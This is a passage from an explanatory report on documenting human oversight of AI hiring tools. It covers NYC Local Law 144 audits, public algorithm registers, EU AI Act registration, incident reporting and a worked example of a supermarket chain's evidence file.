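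They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and carried out some of the audits in the ACLU group's collection.

The Comptroller described the 17 problems as potential violations, and one company can account for several, so the figures do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. They also exclude employers that published no audit. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits, so the city had checked only companies that had at least tried to comply.

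Complaints were unlikely to fill the gap. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department responded that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is unsurprising, because complaints were not reaching it and nobody was looking for employers without audits.

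The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better handling of complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

### Enforcement since the Comptroller's report

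Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in January 2026, and it has since become much more active. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists actions over hidden fees, couriers' pay and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

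The department does not appear to have announced a fine for a missing or defective bias audit by early December. An employer would be unwise to rely on this, because the department now has more staff and a data analysis division, and a missing audit is easy to find once an inspector knows that the employer uses a covered tool.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. Connecticut's notice rules follow the New York model but omit its audit requirement. Employers there may still want to test their tools because courts can consider evidence of such testing in discrimination cases, as Washington Legal Foundation notes.

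### What the published audits made possible

Critics could measure the law's failures only because it had forced some employers to publish bias audits. The city took its sample from lists made at Cornell and the ACLU, and the Comptroller then used that sample to show that the city's reviews were superficial. The ACLU group has released its data and code, so other researchers can check the results or add new audits.

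Publication may also change what employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. This may protect applicants from a biased tool or deprive them of one that is fairer than the recruiters. Readers cannot tell which from the published figures, because the law does not require a comparable audit of human decisions.

Several of the defects look fixable. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. They also recommend that employers keep old versions online and give each tool a version number. These changes would not reveal employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. To find them, the city would need employers to file a short statement of which tools they use and why they think the law does not apply.

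### Registers of public-sector algorithms

Governments have also published **registers**, which are lists of the algorithms or AI systems that public bodies use. A register usually describes each system but, unlike a bias audit, does not have to contain any results.

| Register | What an entry typically contains |
|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Purpose, responsible team, role in the decision, human oversight, data, risks |
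| Dutch algorithm register | Purpose, legal basis, data, human intervention, risks |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessments | Answers to a standard questionnaire and an impact level from I to IV |
| US federal inventories | Purpose, stage of development and, for higher-risk uses, information on safeguards |

Checks so far have mostly found missing entries. In the UK, the standard became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, about 5% of which were in the public register. Some of these systems were still experiments, and the law did not yet require registration. Both countries' registers started slowly but have grown since, so these figures don't show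 how complete they are now.

A Canadian federal directive requires departments to publish an impact assessment before using an automated decision system. In 2024, a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 automated tools in Canadian public bodies, many times the number of published assessments. The comparison is rough because the list includes provincial, local and police tools that the directive does not cover.

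Register entries can also be incomplete or wrong. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 federal agencies had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information on each use, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, but the higher count does not show whether agencies had corrected the earlier mistakes.

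New York City has the same difficulty with its own tools. In a follow-up audit, the State Comptroller found that the city still has no complete inventory and relies on its agencies to report what they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. That list could still be incomplete, since nobody has an independent count to compare it with. The city also lacks a formal process for complaints about AI. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to create one. The office was due by June, but by September the city had announced little about its work.

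An independent count can be inexpensive. Auditors could pick 50 software contracts at random, identify the products that use AI to help make decisions about people, and look for them in the register. If 20 products do and only eight of those have entries, more than half of such systems are probably missing from the register.

Defenders of registers can point to uses that would have been difficult without them. In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found in the US Justice Department's inventory that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's image-recognition software, Rekognition. Entries also name systems, which makes it much easier for journalists and lawyers to request documents about them. It is harder to find cases in which a benefit claimant or job applicant used an entry to challenge a decision. Most people would first have to know that the register exists and which of the listed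 systems was used in their case.

### The EU database

The EU is building a database in which providers will register their high-risk systems. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, public authorities must also register their own use of most Annex III systems. If a provider has not registered a system as required, Article 26(8) forbids public authorities to use it and requires them to tell the provider or distributor that the entry is missing. Article 26 does not apply before December 2027, so there are no deployers' entries to evaluate yet.

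An authority's entry will contain its contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, if one was required, its data protection impact assessment. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a restricted section that contains less information and is closed to the public. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead.

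An applicant could find the chain's ranking tool in the database under the vendor's name, but the database would not show that the chain uses it, because private companies do not have to register their use. In this respect, the EU will give applicants to private employers less information than New York City does, at least where the employer accepts that Local Law 144 applies.

For the public hospital that uses the same tool, the summary of the fundamental rights assessment is the most useful part to read, because the full assessment goes to the authority, not the public. The hospital could write, "In a test with 50 CVs, the tool misread six foreign nursing diplomas. Recruiters now assess applicants with foreign diplomas without a score." A nurse who trained abroad could then ask whether a recruiter had assessed her application without a score. She couldn't do that if the hospital wrote only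 "We identified risks of discrimination and took appropriate measures", which would fit any system in the database.

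## Putting the evidence file together and answering a regulator

The supermarket chain's logs, review records, test results and notices are in several systems and have different owners. An **evidence file** is an index to them. The AI Act does not require one, but a regulator may ask about a decision long after the recruiter who made it has left, and whoever replies has to find the right records without her help.

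### An index with owners and versions

This extract from the chain's index shows what applied on 28 April 2028, the day it rejected applicant A-7Q4M:

| Item | Owner | Version on that day | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification record | HR systems manager | Version 2, 15 January | New feature or purpose |
| Instructions for use | HR systems manager | Vendor's edition for release 6.3 | Every release |
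| Rules for recruiters | Head of recruitment | Version 5, 1 February | New instructions or settings |
| Data protection impact assessment | Privacy manager | Version 3, 20 January | New data, risk or model |
| Applicant notice | Head of recruitment | Notice 4, version 3, 1 February | Any change to how recruiters review |
| Log export | IT department | March export, time-stamped | Monthly |
| Seeded test | Test manager | March test, 40 of 100 errors caught | Yearly and after a model change |

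Each item also has a deputy owner and a fixed review date. The triggers matter more than the dates, because a document that the chain reviews only in January could be wrong for eleven months after a February update. The chain keeps every version with its start and end dates, so it can reconstruct the file for any day.

The vendor has to announce model changes 30 days ahead. When it announces release 6.4 for 1 June, the HR systems manager opens a release sheet that lists every item the change could affect. Each owner either updates the item or confirms that it needs no change. The notice states that a recruiter reads the application before seeing the score. Release 6.4 displays the score beside the applicant's name by default, which would make that statement false, so the head of recruitment has the setting changed before the release goes live.

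A supplier can also replace the underlying model without releasing a new version of the tool, so the IT department compares the model versions in the log with the release sheets once a month. If a version has no sheet, somebody changed the model without notifying the others in the chain.

### Tracing one decision

The records for a single applicant need shared identifiers, so that each leads to the next:

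| Date in 2028 | Record | Identifier that links it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Delivery of notice 4, version 3 | A-7Q4M |
| 14 March | Log entry 2028-002431 | A-7Q4M and RR-2431 |
| 28 April | Review record RR-2431 | 2028-002431 |
| 28 April | Rejection email | RR-2431 |
| May | Explanation letter | RR-2431 |

Once a year, the chain picks 60 rejection emails at random and traces each one back to the notice. It starts from the emails because a search that started from the review records would miss any rejection that has no review record. At five minutes per email, the check takes five hours.

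If all 60 records are complete, the chain can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its rejections have incomplete records. If 5% did, a sample of 60 would include none of them only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A sample of ten would be much weaker evidence, because it would include none of them 60% of the time.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. It requires risk and impact assessments, document control, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of faults. These routines help keep an evidence file up to date. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

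A certificate is reasonable evidence that the routines exist, but it covers only the activities named in its scope. The vendor's certificate may cover software development at its head office, but not the work of the chain's recruiters. Sharma warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that a vendor's certifications cannot replace a deployer's own evidence.

Even a certificate for the chain itself would not show that a particular recruiter read a particular CV, because auditors work from samples. It also would not create a legal presumption that the chain complies with the AI Act. The quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026 is a separate European document for providers.

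### A request for proof of oversight

Applicant A-7Q4M complains to the market surveillance authority. On 8 January 2029, the authority asks the chain to prove that people oversaw the CV-ranking tool between March and May 2028, and gives it 15 working days to reply. A bank would normally receive such a request about credit scoring from its financial supervisor, under the European Commission's *Article 74*. The article also lets authorities do some checks remotely.

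The chain names one contact person, confirms the scope of the request in writing and checks that the legal hold from her first complaint still applies. It then sends:

| What the authority wants to know | What the chain sends |
|---|---|
| Who oversaw the tool? | Appointment letters, training records, account permissions |
| Did they have enough time? | Applications and review hours for every week, including the busiest |
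| What did they do? | Log entries and review records for all 160 applicants for the job |
| Could they change the result? | Overrides and their outcomes; the last test of the stop function |
| Did they catch errors? | The seeded test, and what the chain did about its result |

The chain should include the seeded test, in which the recruiters missed 60 of 100 errors. The authority asked for proof of oversight, and a reply with only the favourable records could be misleading.

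Some material stays behind or goes out in a different form:

| Material | What the chain does | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Other applicants' names | Sends codes and offers the names if the authority needs them | Data minimisation under the GDPR |
| Irrelevant health details in reviewers' notes | Blacks them out and marks the place | The same |
| Outside lawyers' advice | Withholds it and lists it | Legal privilege, as far as national law recognises it |
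| Records of other tools | Leaves them out | Outside the request |
| Source code and training data | Refers the authority to the vendor | The chain does not have them |
| Vendor's trade secrets in the manual | Sends them, marked confidential | None for withholding them |

Trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse a regulator's request, because *Article 78* of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect intellectual property and confidential business information. The chain's contract with the vendor should therefore allow disclosure to authorities.

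Article 74 entitles authorities to full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found those checks insufficient.

The cover letter needs as much care as the attachments. In the first draft, the chain writes, "Our recruiters spend ten minutes on every application." Ten minutes is the annual average, but in one week in April, when 900 applications arrived, the average fell to four. The chain replaces the sentence with the weekly figures. It also says that it cannot find the training record for one recruiter's refresher course, and it labels the head of recruitment's January 2029 statement as a later recollection.

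A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €20 million for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to a regulator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, authorities must also consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, so admitting a gap in the evidence is likely to lead to a smaller fine than creating a document to fill it.

### A serious incident

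On 4 September 2028, the monthly check finds a problem that followed an update on 1 August. In August, the tool labelled 150 of 500 men "high fit" but only 4 of 400 women. The recruiters, who see the score after their first judgement, invited 50 men and 10 women. In July, they had invited men and women at about the same rate.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a **serious incident** as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several kinds of harm, including death, serious damage to property and the infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the last kind narrowly, as significant interference with these rights on a large scale. It sets no numerical threshold, but one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. The figures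 suggest that the tool influenced the chain's recruiters. They could still have invited the women, so the tool did not strictly exclude anyone, but the Act's definition also covers indirect harm.

Besides the duty to report a risk and suspend use, Article 26(5) contains a separate duty for serious incidents. The deployer must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This second duty does not mention suspension, but a tool that has just disadvantaged 400 women clearly presents a risk, so the chain follows both:

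| Time | What the chain does |
|---|---|
| 4 September, 9:00 | Records who noticed the pattern and when |
| 9:20 | Saves the settings, exports the log, orders a legal hold and switches off the ranking |
| 10:00 | Informs the vendor by phone and email |
| 10:30 | Informs the distributor and the market surveillance authority |
| 5 September, 10:00 | Takes over the vendor's reporting duty if the vendor has not answered |
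| 19 September | Last day for the formal report |

The draft guidance defines "immediately" as within 24 hours and treats a provider that does not answer in that time as unreachable. Article 73, which normally requires the provider to report, then applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a reporting deadline of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if somebody has died. It allows an incomplete first report.

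The limit is two days for a **widespread infringement**, which can mean the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three Member States at once. A chain with stores in three countries might fall under this rule, but this is uncertain because the infringement must also harm people's collective interests, and the draft's examples of these are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. The chain doesn't need to settle whether the rule applies if it sends a short first report by 6 September.

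Repairing the tool may destroy evidence. A provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, configuration changes, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. If the vendor reinstalled the July version, it might be impossible to find out what the August update had done. The chain therefore saves the settings before it switches off the ranking, and asks the vendor to keep a copy of the faulty version.

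The draft excludes incidents caused by users' wrong and unexpected use of the system, so the vendor may blame the recruiters. The chain can answer with the instructions for use, its settings and the review records for August.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft template, has five parts: administrative details, the system, the incident, the provider's analysis and general comments. The chain can complete the first three from its file, including the software version and the time of detection. One field is for the number of "users affected". The tool's users are three recruiters, so the chain also reports the 400 women in the description. The chain has little reason to delay, because submitting the form is not an admission that the system failed, and a final report can conclude that the incident was not reportable.

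The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification and inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights. Meanwhile, different recruiters reread the 400 women's applications without scores, which takes 67 hours. When an authority sets a fine, it also considers action taken to reduce the harm.

The Commission was due to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft that September, with some passages still blank. Latvia's central bank still lists it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The reporting duties for tools like the chain's start on 2 December 2027.

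### How files fail

During readiness assessments, Sharma, a consultant, asked about a dozen organisations whether they could produce, within a week, a record of how they used their high-risk systems. Most could not, because staff had assumed the supplier's documents would cover their own work. This is one consultant's experience with paying clients rather than a survey, but it is one of the few accounts of what deployers' files contain.

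Some of these clients had policies that nobody had connected to the systems. They could show a retention policy, for example, but not that it covered the AI tool or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. When Sharma asked about incidents, they often had no escalation path or threshold for suspending use. Uber had a similar problem in the Amsterdam court, where its review protocols could not make up for missing evidence from individual cases.

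A document can also **contradict other records**. For example, Dun & Bradstreet sent a customer a score that did not fit the refusal of her phone contract. If the chain's rule requires logs to be kept for 15 months but the oldest entry is six months old, an inspector will believe the log rather than the rule.

Generic documents are hard to recognise because they often look complete. Sharma's clients offered an organisational chart as proof of oversight, although it did not show who could overrule the system or when. In New York, the bias audits of four employers appeared to contain the same vendor analyses. A simple test is to replace the company's name with a competitor's. If the document is still just as accurate, it probably contains little about the company's own use of the tool.

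A document written late still has some value as evidence if it carries its true date. In 2023, the UK's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, before launch. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The new assessment could show that Snap had dealt with the risks by then, but not that it had done so before millions of people used the chatbot. Backdating a document removes even this limited value, and the file's creation date or an old email will often reveal the backdating.

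### Which gaps software can find

Checking a file by hand takes time, so several companies are trying to automate this. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) at the travel technology company Amadeus tested a program that reads completed compliance questionnaires and identifies what is missing. They defined 20 types of gap in accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, such as a retention period that is too short or an interface that does not let people intervene.

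The program first applies fixed rules that look for telltale phrases. It passes unclear answers to a language model, which can choose only from the defined types. A final step compares all the answers and removes gaps that another answer clearly resolves.

The test used 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

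| Method | Gaps found, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The group's program | 32 | 8 |
| General language model with a few examples | 24 | 29 |
| Advanced document search | 17 | 54 |
| Simple document search | 5 | 36 |

The program was clearly better than the alternatives, and 87% of the five remedies it ranked highest for each gap were relevant. It did best when it could apply a simple rule. It made no mistakes on log retention, where it only had to compare the stated period with six months. However, the published overview lists this gap for just one of the nine systems. The program was much less reliable at judging whether overseers had enough information about the system.

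The sample is small, and the group did not systematically measure how often its two experts agreed. More fundamentally, the program reads only what an organisation writes about itself. If the chain wrote "we keep logs for 15 months", the program would find no gap, even if the tool deleted them after six. Driouich and colleagues warn of false assurance and want experts to review the output.

The chain can find many other gaps by comparing its records directly, which needs only simple scripts:

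| Gap | Can software find it? |
|---|---|
| Log entries missing before the retention period ends | Yes, from the date of the oldest entry |
| Rejection without a review record | Yes, by matching identifiers |
| Model version without a release sheet | Yes, by comparing two lists |
| Document created after the date it bears | Often, from the file's history |
| Same reason copied into 60 reviews | Yes, but a person must judge whether it was justified |
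| Reason that is specific but untrue | Rarely |
| Recruiter who has authority on paper but fears using it | No |

### What the file costs

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost organisations using high-risk AI about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use. That looks low for a large employer. At an assumed €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, or one minute for each of the chain's 12,000 applications, while the ten-minute reviews cost €80,000.

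The evidence is cheaper than the review itself:

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Writing review records | 160 |
| Explaining decisions to applicants | 118 |
| Maintaining the index, release sheets and monthly checks | 120 |
| Re-examining overrides | 60 |
| Reviewing seeded test cases | 17 |
| Tracing 60 decisions | 5 |
| Total | 480 |

This comes to €19,200, or €1.60 per application, excluding legal advice, vendor fees and the work of writing the test cases. The hours for the index are an assumption, and they are a greater burden for small firms. A company with 300 applicants could review them all in 50 hours, but the same upkeep would take 120 hours.

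Small firms get limited relief. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments simplify documentation duties for small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies. This mainly helps providers, since Article 26, which covers deployers, names few documents to simplify. Small deployers also benefit from lower limits on fines. Member States must consider these firms' economic viability when imposing penalties, and can issue warnings instead of fines.

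A small employer can save more by doing the work in the right order. Sharma recommends starting with the inventory, then recording each system's classification, naming who oversees the riskiest ones, and only then testing logs and incident procedures. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published 16 non-binding practical guides.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August, national authorities and the Commission began enforcing the parts of the Act already in force, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The first known requests went to AI companies. On 1 September, the Commission asked more than 30 of them about safety, security and copyright, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). These subjects match the duties of developers of general-purpose models, not those of deployers. In November,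 the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

As of early December, no authority appears to have announced that it has requested a deployer's evidence under the AI Act or penalised a deployer for lacking it. Some deployers may have received requests, since authorities rarely publish routine ones. The Dutch fine against Uber in August concerned missing human intervention, but it was for breaches of data protection law.

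The main reason is probably that Article 26 does not apply yet. Many countries were also slow to prepare. By March, only eight Member States had notified the Commission of their market surveillance contact points, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The consultant Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that the Commission's list of 7 September still showed several countries without a designated authority. A deployer in one of these countries may not hear from a market surveillance authority for some time, but its data protection authority can already ask how it reviews automated decisions.
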